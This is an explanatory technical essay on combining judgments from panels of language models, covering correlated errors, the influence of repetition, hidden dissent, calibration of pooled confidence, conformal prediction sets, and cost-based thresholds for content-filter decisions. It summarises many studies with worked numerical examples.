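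Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as human reviewers' scores agreed with one another. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. Together, the eight reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised. An aggregator given only those reviews would have no information about the missed weaknesses.

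The researchers also had nine AI adjudicators decide whether to accept each paper. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human ones. All nine chose to accept one paper that the conference had rejected after reading its AI reviews, but most rejected it when they read the human reviews instead.

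Part of that gap is expected, because the conference used the same human reviews to make its decisions. But even 5.8% is far more than independent errors would produce. If each adjudicator disagreed with the conference half the time, independently of the others, all nine would disagree on only 0.2% of papers. Many unanimous mistakes could occur if the adjudicators all tended to favor acceptance. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that four of six AI reviewers rated at least 80% of papers "weak accept" or higher.

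### What agreement with people shows

All these figures measure agreement with people, who can also be wrong. Newsroom America points out that the main measure of missed weaknesses leaves out problems that only the AI reviewers noticed. Some of the human complaints may also have been mistaken. If all eight models recognized a good idea that human reviewers undervalued, that would count as eight matching errors.

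A language model aggregator could plausibly repeat the panel's mistake. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews of journal articles beat expert human reviews on every measure they could construct. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that King and Worthington used ChatGPT to compare human reviews with ones by Claude Opus, so the result may partly reflect tastes that the two models share. Former editors also compared the reviews, but Li doubts they read the papers closely enough to judge scientific depth.

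Human reviewers may not be independent of AI either. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) suggests that reviews of the same conference paper now repeat one another's criticisms more than they used to, although it can't show that reviewers' use of language models caused the change.

Planted errors provide a firmer standard because researchers know what the reviewers should find. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI judges checked reviews against a list of planted errors, and their verdicts correlated at 0.90 or more. When the judges had to decide without a list whether other criticisms were valid, the correlation was only 0.32 to 0.58.

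Measuring the panel's agreement with people is still useful for finding gaps. A human reviewer may raise a valid problem that none of the eight models mentioned, even if the panel's reviews are otherwise good. But a low agreement score isn't enough to show that the panel's overall judgment was wrong.

### Copies that look like confirmations

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested how repetition affects language models, using claims about invented people, which the models couldn't check against anything they knew. After one news report, phi4, a model with 14 billion parameters, accepted 21% of the false claims. After three identical reports from different outlets, it accepted 90%. For the smaller Llama 3.2, acceptance rose from 6% to 71%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after a single report, so copies could raise its rate only slightly. Gemini 2.5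 Pro went from 64% to 76%, which could be chance.

The effect didn't keep growing, and with ten copies phi4 accepted only 50% of the false claims. It also depended on the names attached to the reports. When all three copies were attributed to one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. A panel that passes on one article under five model names may create the same false impression of variety.

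Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, measured how repetition affects a choice between answers. They took 220 competition mathematics problems and four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, which they combined in groups of three. Each model attempted each problem three times. When the models disagreed, the researchers showed each one a single solution for every distinct answer, rewritten in the same plain style, and asked it to choose. Then they asked again, in one of four ways:

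| Second time | Wrong choices that changed | Right choices that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Same solutions again | 44.2% | 11.7% |
| Order reversed | 48.3% | 14.0% |
| Exact copy of a rival solution added | 56.2% | 18.9% |
| Different solution with the same rival answer added | 59.8% | 19.1% |

In the last two rows, the model's chosen answer was in the minority because it appeared once and its strongest rival appeared twice. An exact copy of the rival contains no new evidence, but the model changed its choice more often when one was added than when it was just asked again. The difference was 12 percentage points for wrong choices and 7 points for right ones.

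The researchers use this bias as a test. If a model keeps its answer even when the rival appears twice, the answer is more likely to be right. On problems where the models still disagreed after the first round of choices, 30.3% of those choices were right. Among the choices that passed the test in the last row, 46.9% were right, so more than half were still wrong.

The majority vote was right 72.2% of the time, and at least one solution was right 83.6% of the time. The full method recovered 53.6% of the right answers the vote missed and kept 98.4% of those the vote found, a net gain of about 5 percentage points. When all three models favor an answer, the method accepts it without testing it, so it doesn't catch mistakes that all three share.

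### Persuasive reasons

Impossible statistics can still make a claim more persuasive. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) showed six models individual claims and asked for a statistical review of each. The models criticized every claim, including the valid ones. When a source containing the same fabricated statistics appeared among several others, the models questioned the statistics much less often, and usually endorsed the source even when they did question them. Without the statistics, the source had almost no influence.

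Writing style can also affect an AI judge's decisions. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. In the mathematics experiment, rewriting every solution in plain prose raised the final accuracy on disputed problems from 61.3% to 63.4%. Accuracy rose in eight of the 12 combinations of judging model and panel, fell in three and stayed the same in one.

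These experiments don't directly test what happens when several models give the same polished but mistaken reason. In that case, repetition and fluency would both make the reason more persuasive, and rewriting it in plain language would remove only some of its influence.

### Dissent that disappears from the summary

A written summary can completely hide a disagreement that a four-to-one vote would at least show. In the recall example, the aggregator could write that "the listing shows a completed recall repair", which is true but omits the fifth model's point.

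Evidence on how often an aggregator repeats the panel's mistake is limited. *LLM Councils Show Groupthink*, an informal forum post, describes an experiment with a council of models that review one another's answers before a final summary. The experiment used Claude Sonnet to break the answers into separate ideas, then grouped the ones that meant the same thing. Two judges rated the ideas without knowing which model had produced them or whether the council had kept them. The council kept only a minority of the good ideas, and its review stage seemed to favor those that several models shared.

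Every summary leaves something out, and many good ideas wouldn't change the decision. A better test would be to plant one decisive objection in a single panel member's answer and check whether it appears in the summary.

### When the models read one another first

If panel members see one another's answers before giving their own, their agreement becomes harder to interpret. A panel that starts out split three to two can end up unanimous. An aggregator that receives only the final answers can't tell this panel from one that agreed from the beginning.

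In Wei and colleagues' study, the models' ratings moved closer together after they read one another's reviews, but not closer to the human ratings. The shared errors persisted through the rebuttal, the discussion and the area chair's decision. If the models had been correcting one another's mistakes, their ratings would probably have moved at least somewhat toward the human ratings, even if those are imperfect.

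*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested teams of ten copies of one small model on difficult mathematics and multiple-choice questions. In one condition the copies debated for three rounds, and in another each copy reviewed its own answer without seeing the others. Debate tended to amplify errors, and the teams often did worse than a single model working alone. Models from different families may gain more from exchanging reasons. In Schneider and Schramm's forecasting study, reading one another's reasons slightly helped three different models but not three copies of one model.

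The simplest precaution is to save every model's answer before any model sees another's. The builder can then let the models discuss the question, and check afterward whether they changed their answers because of a specific fact or just moved toward the majority. But separate answers can still miss the same thing, as the first round of conference reviews did.

### How good an aggregator must be to overturn a majority

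*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where one model disagrees with two others. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, then debated for two rounds. They ended with a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of these, or 25.5%.

The researchers compared several rules for deciding when to overturn the majority. In one, GPT-4o read the whole debate and decided. Another, Minority Sentinel, was a fitted classifier that used 22 features of the debate, such as how often each side's arguments won agreement and whether the lone model kept its position.

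| Rule | Right changes | Wrong changes | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the lone model | 175 | 511 | −336 |
| GPT-4o chooses | 70 | 94 | −24 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +30 |

If both kinds of mistake cost the same, a rule beats the majority vote only if more than half of its changes are right. Let m be the share of splits in which the lone model is right. A rule that overturns a share c of the wrong majorities and a share w of the right ones improves accuracy when

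c ÷ w > (1 − m) ÷ m

With m at 25.5%, the rule must be at least 2.9 times as likely to overturn a wrong majority as a right one. GPT-4o overturned 40.0% of the wrong majorities and 18.4% of the right ones, a ratio of 2.2. It could tell the two apart somewhat, but not well enough. Minority Sentinel's ratio was about 13.

The majority is right 74.5% of the time, so an aggregator that is equally accurate in both kinds of split has to be right more often than that to do better than the majority. By the same count, GPT-4o's choices were right 71.0% of the time.

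The required ratio also depends on the questions. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the lone model was right in 47% of splits, so a ratio of 1.1 would be enough. On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, it was right in only 14%, so the ratio would have to exceed 6.1.

GPT-4o may have replaced fewer right answers with wrong ones than the table suggests. The count treats the majority as right in all 511 of the other splits, but both answers could have been wrong on many of these questions, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. If the majority was right in all 511, the vote was right about 74% of the time both on splits and on the remaining questions. That would be odd, because questions that divide the panel should be harder.

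The classifier's advantage may also be overstated. It learned from labelled splits, while GPT-4o was given no labelled cases. He and colleagues also chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they scored. With the best single threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain fell from 1.7 to 1.1 percentage points. Eight of the classifier's 22 features were GPT-4o's own assessments of the debate, but without them it still made 32 right changes and seven wrong ones.

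The split results help explain why language models sometimes follow the majority and sometimes, as Alur and colleagues found with forecasts, give outliers too much weight. GPT-4o sided with the lone dissenter 164 times, close to the 175 times the dissenter was right, so it had no strong overall lean toward either side. But it often chose the wrong side, staying with a wrong majority 105 times and following a wrong dissenter 94 times.

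The aggregator's mistake may depend on what it reads. Repeating a claim about an invented person had a large effect when models had no way to check it. But a lone forecast with an unusual argument may have an advantage over nine forecasts with similar explanations, because a language model might count the nine as a single argument and give each side equal weight.

### Removing copies without discarding evidence

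Removing duplicates before they reach the aggregator can work well. Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into 15,084 real news articles, then gave the judge only one article from each group of detected copies. For exact copies, phi4's acceptance of false claims fell from around 60% to 9%. For copies that a language model had reworded, it fell to 14%, or to 34% if the rewriter also added invented details. The filter also reduced acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

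Finding the copies is the hard part. A standard text-similarity test caught none of the articles that language models had rewritten. A second test caught most of them by checking whether a report mentions any people, places or organizations that an earlier one didn't, but it recognized only 17% of naturally occurring articles that came from the same source. Panel members also put things in their own words, so it may be easier to have them cite their sources, then group the answers by source.

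Just telling the aggregator that several reports have one source is less dependable. With that note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims supported by three identical reports, but phi4 still accepted 82% and Llama 3.2 74%. Gemini also accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rate as false ones, so the note made it more skeptical but didn't help it tell true from false. When the three reports were worded differently, Gemini accepted 36% of the false claims despite the note.

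Counting each source once can also discard evidence. Suppose three models read the same document and each is right 65% of the time. They all answer yes to a question for which the prior probability of yes was 50%. If their errors are independent, the probability that the answer is yes is now 86.5%. If their errors correlate at 0.3, it is 74%, and if they are always right or wrong together, it is 65%. An aggregator that treats the three answers as one will give 65% in all three cases.

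Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested language model aggregators on simulated reports for which the correct probabilities could be calculated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed an instruction to count each source once in all 744 test cases. When reports from the same source erred independently, this instruction changed their answers from almost perfect to typically off by 21 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when the errors were independent, but better when the reports were exact copies. The prompts stated how reliable and how closely linked the reports were, but someone building a real panel would have to estimate both.

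A reasonable compromise is to show the aggregator each distinct argument once, along with the number of models that made it and the sources they used. The builder should still keep the original vote or average as the default, because removing duplicates could otherwise make a four-to-one split among the models look like a tie.

### Another family and visible dissent

An aggregator from a different model family is likely to find some different problems. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same AI model shared 52.2% of their combined findings, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. This doesn't show that the additional findings were correct, and the overlap between different models was still large.

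Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using different models, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and made the panel's scores more accurate. An outside aggregator is still worth testing, but the builder shouldn't assume it will catch the panel's mistakes.

The aggregator's verdict should also come with any dissent, including the dissenter's reason and evidence. The builder can copy these directly from the saved answers so that the aggregator can't omit or soften them. Someone who checked all 686 splits in the *Minority Sentinel* data would have found the lone model right about one time in four.

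Unanimous answers need a different check. *JuryProbe* (2026) looks for signs that a panel tends to miss the same false claims, and has the riskiest "accept" verdicts checked against outside evidence. In the *Minority Sentinel* data, neither the majority nor a lone dissenter was right on about 275 questions, compared with 175 on which a dissenter was right.

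## What agreement and spread say about uncertainty

Suppose five models estimate the cost of a bridge at $92, $96, $100, $104 and $108 million. The average is $100 million. The usual way to judge its precision is to divide the standard deviation of the estimates, $6.3 million, by the square root of five, which gives a standard error of $2.8 million. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from $94.5 million to $105.5 million.

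That calculation is right only if the models err independently. Suppose past projects show that each model's errors have a standard deviation of $10 million and that any two models' errors correlate at 0.6. The average of k estimates, each with variance s² and pairwise correlation r, has variance s²(1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k, the formula behind the effective number of votes. For the five estimates here, that is 100 × 3.4 ÷ 5 = 68, so the standard error is $8.2 million, almost three times the figure calculated from the spread of the estimates. An interval from $94.5 million to $105.5 million would contain the real cost only about half the time. A 95% interval that accounts for the correlation would run from $84 million to $116 million.

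The spread among the five estimates understates the uncertainty because the shared part of the error moves them all together. Their variance is on average only s²(1 − r), or 40 here. Adding models makes the understatement worse. With twenty, the true standard error is still 7.9, but the one calculated from the spread drops to 1.4.

Neither figure includes a bias that is the same on every project. If all five models leave out the price of land and come in $15 million too low on average, the typical error of their average rises to about $17 million (the square root of 68 + 15²), but the spread doesn't change. A builder with labelled cases can instead measure how far the panel's past averages were from the truth, because those errors include both the bias and the correlation.

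### How often unanimous verdicts are right

The same approach works for votes. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. If they had erred independently, their unanimous verdicts would have been right about 99.99% of the time. The other vote patterns were also much less reliable than independence would imply:

| Votes | Items | Panel right, % | 95% interval | Right if independent, % |
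|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9 | 87–94 | 99.99 |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7 | 72–84 | 99.9 |
| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9 | 54–71 | 99.1 |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6 | 56–72 | 94.4 |
| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6 | 38–56 | 72.1 |
| Split among all three labels | 111 | 54 | 45–63 | – |

Agreement is informative here, since unanimous verdicts were far more reliable than narrow majorities. The error rate rose from 9% to 21% when just one member dissented. Accuracy was about the same at 7–2 and 6–3, so it makes sense to merge those rows and use 64% for both.

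You can build a table like this for another panel by running it on labelled cases, sorting the cases by vote pattern and counting how often the majority was right in each group. If the panel gives probabilities, you can group the cases by ranges of the pooled forecast instead. The uncertainty intervals matter because some groups will be small. A panel that makes no mistakes on 50 unanimous cases could still have a true error rate of nearly 6%.

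The table stops applying when the mix of cases changes, even if the models stay the same. Suppose the five judges in a content filter unanimously flag 60% of harmful posts and 1% of harmless ones. If half of the labelled posts are harmful, a unanimous flag is right 98% of the time. If only 2% of live posts are harmful, it is right 55% of the time. The builder should count flags and passes separately and adjust the counts to the share of harmful posts in real use. The builder also needs a new table when a model version or prompt changes.

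### Three models that nearly always say "Buy"

A table of vote patterns doesn't help if the panel almost always votes the same way. *Unanimously Bullish*, the study in which the majority vote of three models was no more accurate than a typical model, followed daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks from February to November 2026. A "Buy" counted as right if the stock was higher about a month later.

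When all three models made a call on the same stock, they all said "Buy" 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after the market had fallen. In calm markets, these unanimous calls were right 61.9% of the time, while 53.2% of all the stocks' monthly returns were positive. After a fall, the unanimous calls were right 69.0% of the time, while 61.9% of returns were positive. So a unanimous "Buy" was right seven to nine percentage points more often than betting that every stock would rise.

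Even that difference is uncertain, because it comes from only 97 calls in calm markets and 58 after a fall, and many of the month-long periods overlap. No other vote pattern occurred more than twice in either kind of market, so there is nothing to compare unanimity with. The study also proves that if the models' shared leaning toward "Buy" is strong enough, the accuracy of a unanimous "Buy" approaches the share of stocks that rise anyway.

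Always predicting "Buy" can be reasonable. If every stock has a 53% chance of rising, "Buy" is the best guess for all of them. But then each model's confidence is barely above 50%, while a three-to-nothing vote makes the panel look certain. Asking for probabilities would have shown how unsure the models were. The error correlation of 0.96 is also partly automatic, since models that make the same call are always right or wrong together.

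### The uncertainty each aggregator reports

Different aggregators can turn the same judgments into very different levels of confidence. If two models each assign an answer an 80% chance of being right, the linear pool gives 80%, while the multiplicative pool, which adds their log odds, gives 94%.

Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, measured how much of that increase is justified. They tested six pairs of open models on each of five benchmarks. The two models exchanged reasons once, and each kept its first answer unless the exchange had raised its confidence enough. If the models agreed after this, the researchers added their log odds. If the models disagreed, the researchers took the more confident model's answer and subtracted the other model's log odds.

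The researchers had calibrated each model's confidence beforehand, but the combined confidence was still too high. They corrected it by multiplying the combined log odds by a number fitted to labelled cases. The multiplier was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65, which would lower the 94% to 86%. A typical pair therefore provided about as much evidence as 1.3 independent models (2 × 0.65). For their main method, the correction cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.100 to 0.055 with one measure of confidence, and from 0.112 to 0.063 with another.

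The correction didn't change the answers, and it barely changed the order of the cases from most to least certain. Extremizing and Platt scaling have the same limitation. A shared mistake that was among the panel's most confident verdicts before the correction will still be among them afterward, so someone who reviews the least certain cases first will reach it near the end.

A fitted aggregator can change the order because it gives the models different weights. The two-category version of CARE, for instance, estimates the probability that an answer is good. But that probability depends on the method's assumptions, and Zhao and colleagues show that leaving out a shared factor biases the estimates.

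The confidence an LLM aggregator states, whether in words or as a number, is often the least reliable measure of uncertainty. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in one presented as the user's. Their confidence did not clearly differ between right and wrong answers. For one group of wrong answers, it was close to zero when the answers were presented as the user's but as high as 60% when they were presented as the model's own. An aggregator that writes a combined answer and then rates it is also rating its own work, so it may help to have the model rate the answer in a new conversation, as someone else's.

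Letting models discuss a problem first doesn't make their stated confidence reliable. When Bertalanič and Fortuna had copies of the small model Ministral debate difficult arithmetic problems, the copies reported an average confidence of 98.1 out of 100, but only 14.4% of their answers were right. In more than half of the Ministral teams, every copy reported exactly the same confidence, so the spread was zero.

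*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that answers given with 90% to 100% confidence after a discussion were right about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for answers given with 60% to 70% confidence. The discussion still made confidence slightly more informative. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 53.5% to 60.6%, where 50% would mean confidence is useless.

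A builder can treat an aggregator's stated confidence as a label rather than a probability, and count how often answers labeled "90%" or "high" are right. If answers with higher labels aren't right more often than those with lower ones, as in that study, it is better to drop the labels.

### Doubt within models and disagreement between them

A pooled forecast of 50% can mean that every model is unsure, or that the models are sure of opposite things. For yes-or-no forecasts, a simple identity separates the two. If p is a model's forecast and m is the panel's average,

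m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of the forecasts

The left side is the total uncertainty in the pooled forecast. The first term on the right is the uncertainty within the individual models' forecasts, and the second is the disagreement between them.

| Four forecasts | Average | Doubt within models | Disagreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
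| 5%, 5%, 95%, 95% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 5% | 0.05 | 0 |

The first panel may have been asked a question that nobody can answer yet. In the second, two models give the wrong answer with high confidence, and checking the models' reasons could show which two. The third has little uncertainty of either kind, which we would see whether its models were right or shared an error.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, do something similar for written answers. They ask a model the same question several times, ask other models too, and score how similar the answers are in meaning, with 1 for the same meaning:

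- Doubt within the model is 1 minus the average similarity of its own answers to one another.
- Total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity of its answers to the other models' answers.
- Disagreement between models is the total minus the doubt within the model.

Suppose a model names the same wrong year ten times. The uncertainty measured from its own answers is zero. If three of four other models consistently name different years, the total uncertainty is 0.75, all of it from disagreement between the models.

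Hamidieh and colleagues tested this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. In the 5% of cases where a model's own answers were most consistent, other models disagreed more with its wrong answers than with its right ones. Asking another model can therefore reveal a confident error that asking the same model again would miss. But the researchers note that the other models must be about as capable as the first and must not be near copies of it. Near copies would agree with the wrong year, so the measured disagreement would be close to zero.

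Models from different companies can also agree on a confident error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports how three language models judged cases that the judging model Jev had confidently gotten wrong. They gave 36 verdicts on such cases in each of three datasets, and 33, 35 and 36 of these repeated Jev's wrong answer. If their errors had been independent, the expected numbers would have been 18, 15 and 28. Checking for disagreement between the models would have caught almost none of these errors. The format may partly explain the agreement, since a rating scale offers fewer ways to be wrong than a question about a year.

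Disagreement can also make a panel look less certain than it should. Asked to name a river in France, one model may say the Seine and another the Loire, and both are right. Wang and Ni (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, collected 12,000 factual questions with different numbers of right answers. Models answered correctly more often when a question had more right answers, but their estimated confidence was lower. To correct this, Wang and Ni add up the confidence of several likely answers. *DiscoUQ* (2026) also goes beyond the vote count, estimating uncertainty from what the models disagree about.

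### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a way of reporting a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. It doesn't require the models to be calibrated or independent. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, apply it to a panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, which debate multiple-choice questions for a fixed number of rounds. The method has four steps:

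1. Each model gives a probability for every option, and a linear pool averages them.
2. For each labelled case, the builder calculates a "surprise" score, which is 1 minus the pooled probability of the right answer.
3. The builder sorts these scores from lowest to highest and picks a cutoff. With 99 labelled cases and a 95% target, it is the 95th score.
4. For a new question, the set contains every option whose surprise score is no higher than the cutoff.

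If the cutoff is 0.90, an option needs a pooled probability of at least 10% to be in the set. For a question with probabilities of 72%, 15%, 8% and 5%, the set would contain the first two options.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new question is drawn from the same source as the 99 labelled ones, the surprise score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The score therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, which would put the right answer in the set. The guarantee holds even for a bad panel, but the sets are large. On ten-option questions with a 95% target, the average set after the last round contained 1.01 options in mathematics and 6.91 in law.

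The sets contained the right answer 93.0% to 97.6% of the time, depending on the subject and the round. The guarantee holds if the builder chooses the round in advance, but not if they stop the debate as soon as a set shrinks to one option. When a set contains more than one option, the method flags the question for a person to review. By the last round, the three models were unanimously wrong on 586 of 4,158 questions, and the method flagged 81.9% of these. It also flagged 31.9% of the questions on which they were unanimously right. About 4% of the unflagged unanimous answers were wrong, compared with 15% of all unanimous answers.

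A much simpler rule, flagging every question on which the top pooled probability was below 95%, did nearly as well as conformal prediction. It caught 79.4% of the unanimous mistakes and flagged 26.8% of the correct answers. Conformal prediction adds the guarantee and a short list of answers for the reviewer. The list is of little use on a yes-or-no question, because a list containing both answers only shows that the panel's judgment is uncertain.

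### Combining intervals from several judges

Wang and colleagues pool first and calibrate afterward. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) describes the other main approach, building a set for each model and then merging the sets. Merging can weaken the guarantee. Suppose each model's set misses the right answer 5% of the time, and the merged set keeps the options that appear in more than half of the sets. The merged set misses only when at least half of the individual sets miss. Since 5% of the sets miss on average, that can happen at most 10% of the time, however the errors are correlated.

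Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, merges intervals for numerical ratings. Each of three language models gets its own interval, and the method takes a weighted average of the lower ends and of the upper ends. This can also exclude the right answer. If one judge's interval is 2 to 3 and another's is 4 to 5, the plain average is 3 to 4, which misses a true rating of 2.5 that the first judge included. Liu restores the guarantee by using a second set of labelled cases to measure how far the true ratings fall outside the merged intervals, then widening every new interval by enough to reach the target.

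In Liu's tests with a 90% target, some methods of building the intervals still covered less than 85% of the true ratings. Small calibration sets are one reason to expect uneven results. Several of the datasets had about 200 examples, and the second calibration step used a tenth of them. With 20 cases, the actual coverage of a 90% interval is typically off by about six percentage points in either direction.

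### When average coverage hides a blind spot

The guarantee is an average over all questions, so the panel can meet it and still fail almost every time on a rare kind of case. Suppose 95% of questions are ordinary, and the sets contain the right answer on 99.5% of them. On the other 5%, the models share a blind spot, and the sets contain the right answer only 10% of the time. Overall coverage is about 95%, which meets the guarantee.

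Something similar happened with Wang and colleagues' mathematics questions, where the models were unanimously wrong on 35 of 676 and the method flagged only four of those. The other 31 are 4.6% of the questions, within the 5% of misses that the target allows. The panel was right so often that sets with a single option reached about 95% coverage, so larger sets weren't needed to meet the target. The more accurate a panel is on average, the more easily its remaining shared mistakes can fit within the allowed misses and go unflagged.

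No method can fully solve this. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) explains that coverage that is right on average can be too high on easy prompts and too low on hard ones, and that an exact guarantee for every individual prompt is impossible without strong assumptions. A builder can get a guarantee for a group of cases chosen in advance, such as posts in a certain dialect, by using labelled cases from that group to calculate a separate cutoff. A 95% target requires at least 19 labelled cases, because with fewer, only a set containing every option meets the guarantee. The builder also has to suspect the blind spot already.

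## Setting thresholds and vetoes for safety decisions

A content filter has to pass or flag each post, so its builder must decide how high the panel's probability of harm has to be before the filter acts. The answer depends on the costs of two mistakes: a miss, which lets a harmful post through, and a false alarm, which flags a harmless one. If the probability of harm is p, passing the post costs on average p times the cost of a miss, and flagging it costs (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

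p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1/20, or 5%. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support counts as a loss of 100 and failing to help as a loss of 1,000, so the school should step in when the chance of dropping out is above 9.1%. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) gets the same threshold for computer security alerts by treating a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

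Ordinary votes don't account for how serious each kind of error is. If five models each put the chance of harm at 10%, all five will vote "harmless", even though 10% is twice the 5% threshold. The builder should ask for probabilities, or have each model vote on whether the chance of harm is above 5%.

Applying the threshold in code is also safer than having a model weigh the consequences. Yamin and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on cases from 20 datasets. The models often acted against their own stated probabilities, and those probabilities shifted when the prompt mentioned the payoffs. Larger models have been more consistent in other tests, though not perfectly.

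### How extremizing can reverse the decision

When five models each give an estimate of 10%, the average is 10% and the filter should flag the post. Extremizing that average away from 50% with the popular multiplier of 1.73 lowers it to 2.2%, and the filter lets the post through.

A false alarm counts here as a loss of 1. If 10% is the right probability, passing 100 such posts gives a loss of 190, and flagging them all gives a loss of 90. If 2.2% is right, passing them gives a loss of about 42, and flagging them about 98. Extremizing when it isn't justified therefore adds 100 to the loss, while failing to extremize when it is justified adds 56.

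The same multiplier changes the decision for every pooled forecast between 5% and 15.4%. That is equivalent to deciding that a miss is only 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 19 times. A builder who adopts the multiplier to improve the average Brier score could make this change without noticing. The effect also depends on the starting point, since extremizing from a base rate of 1% instead of 50% would raise the 10% forecast to 39%.

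*Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) describes a similar reversal in medical screening. In its example, a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for a positive result is a 33% chance of disease. A patient with a 40% chance should get a positive result, but an overconfident model that triples the log odds outputs 22.9%, so the result is negative.

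For a particular panel, the builder can take the labelled cases with pooled forecasts between 5% and 15% and calculate what share were harmful. If that share is clearly above 5%, the filter should flag cases in that range.

The choice of pooling formula can also change the decision. In the earlier example of a lone dissenter, four models give 2% and one gives 60%. The linear pool gives 13.6%, which is above the threshold, while the log-odds pool gives 4.6% and the median is 2%, both below it. The log-odds result would also justify action if a miss were 21 times as harmful as a false alarm instead of 19 times, and nobody knows the harm of a missed threat precisely enough to tell those ratios apart.

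### Adding a review

The filter is less sensitive to these choices if it can also send posts for review. Suppose a review is a fifth as bad as a false alarm and always finds the right answer. Review is then the best option when p is between about 1% and 80%. The filter should pass posts below that range and block posts above it.

With this rule, the post with the lone dissenter goes to review whether the pooled forecast is 13.6%, 4.6% or 2%. The post that five models put at 10% also goes to review, with or without extremizing. If a review is half as bad as a false alarm, the range for review narrows to between 2.6% and 50%, which excludes the median forecast of 2%.

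Sometimes nobody is available to review, so an automated system must act on every case. Messoudi and Mansar (2026) study such systems in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* and have them take the more cautious action when they are unsure. For example, a filter that is unsure about a post would block it.

### Testing a threshold on labelled cases

A 5% threshold works only if the panel's probabilities are accurate near 5%. Good calibration on one task doesn't guarantee such accuracy on another. In Messoudi and Mansar's tests, the judging model Jev's stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 3.4 percentage points on one moderation dataset, but by 29 points when it judged the relevance of scientific documents.

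Messoudi and Mansar set a limit on the share of harmful cases among those the system passes. If the probabilities were calibrated, passing only cases with a predicted probability of harm below 5% would keep this share below 5%. On six datasets covering moderation, safety and document search, the share exceeded the limit in about half of the settings with simple ways of choosing the threshold, and in 7.8% with a method called Learn Then Test.

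The method tries a list of thresholds in an order fixed beforehand, starting with the strictest. For each one, it counts the labelled cases that the system would pass and how many of those are harmful. It then calculates the probability of seeing so few harmful cases if the true share of harmful cases among those passed were exactly at the limit, and stops when this probability rises above 10%. With a limit of 5%, a threshold qualifies if the system passes 45 labelled cases and none is harmful, or if it passes 77 and one is harmful. If no threshold qualifies, the system takes the cautious action every time.

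These tests used single models, but a builder can apply the method to a panel's pooled probability. Because the limit is an average, some passed cases can be much riskier than others. A system that meets a 5% limit may still pass posts that a cost-based threshold of 5% would flag.

### Majority votes and single vetoes

If the checkers give only verdicts, the builder has to decide how many flags are enough to act on. With five checkers, a majority rule requires three flags. A single-veto rule requires only one, so it can produce many false alarms even though it sounds safer. If each of the five checkers flags 5% of harmless posts and they err independently, 22.6% of harmless posts will get at least one flag (1 − 0.95⁵).

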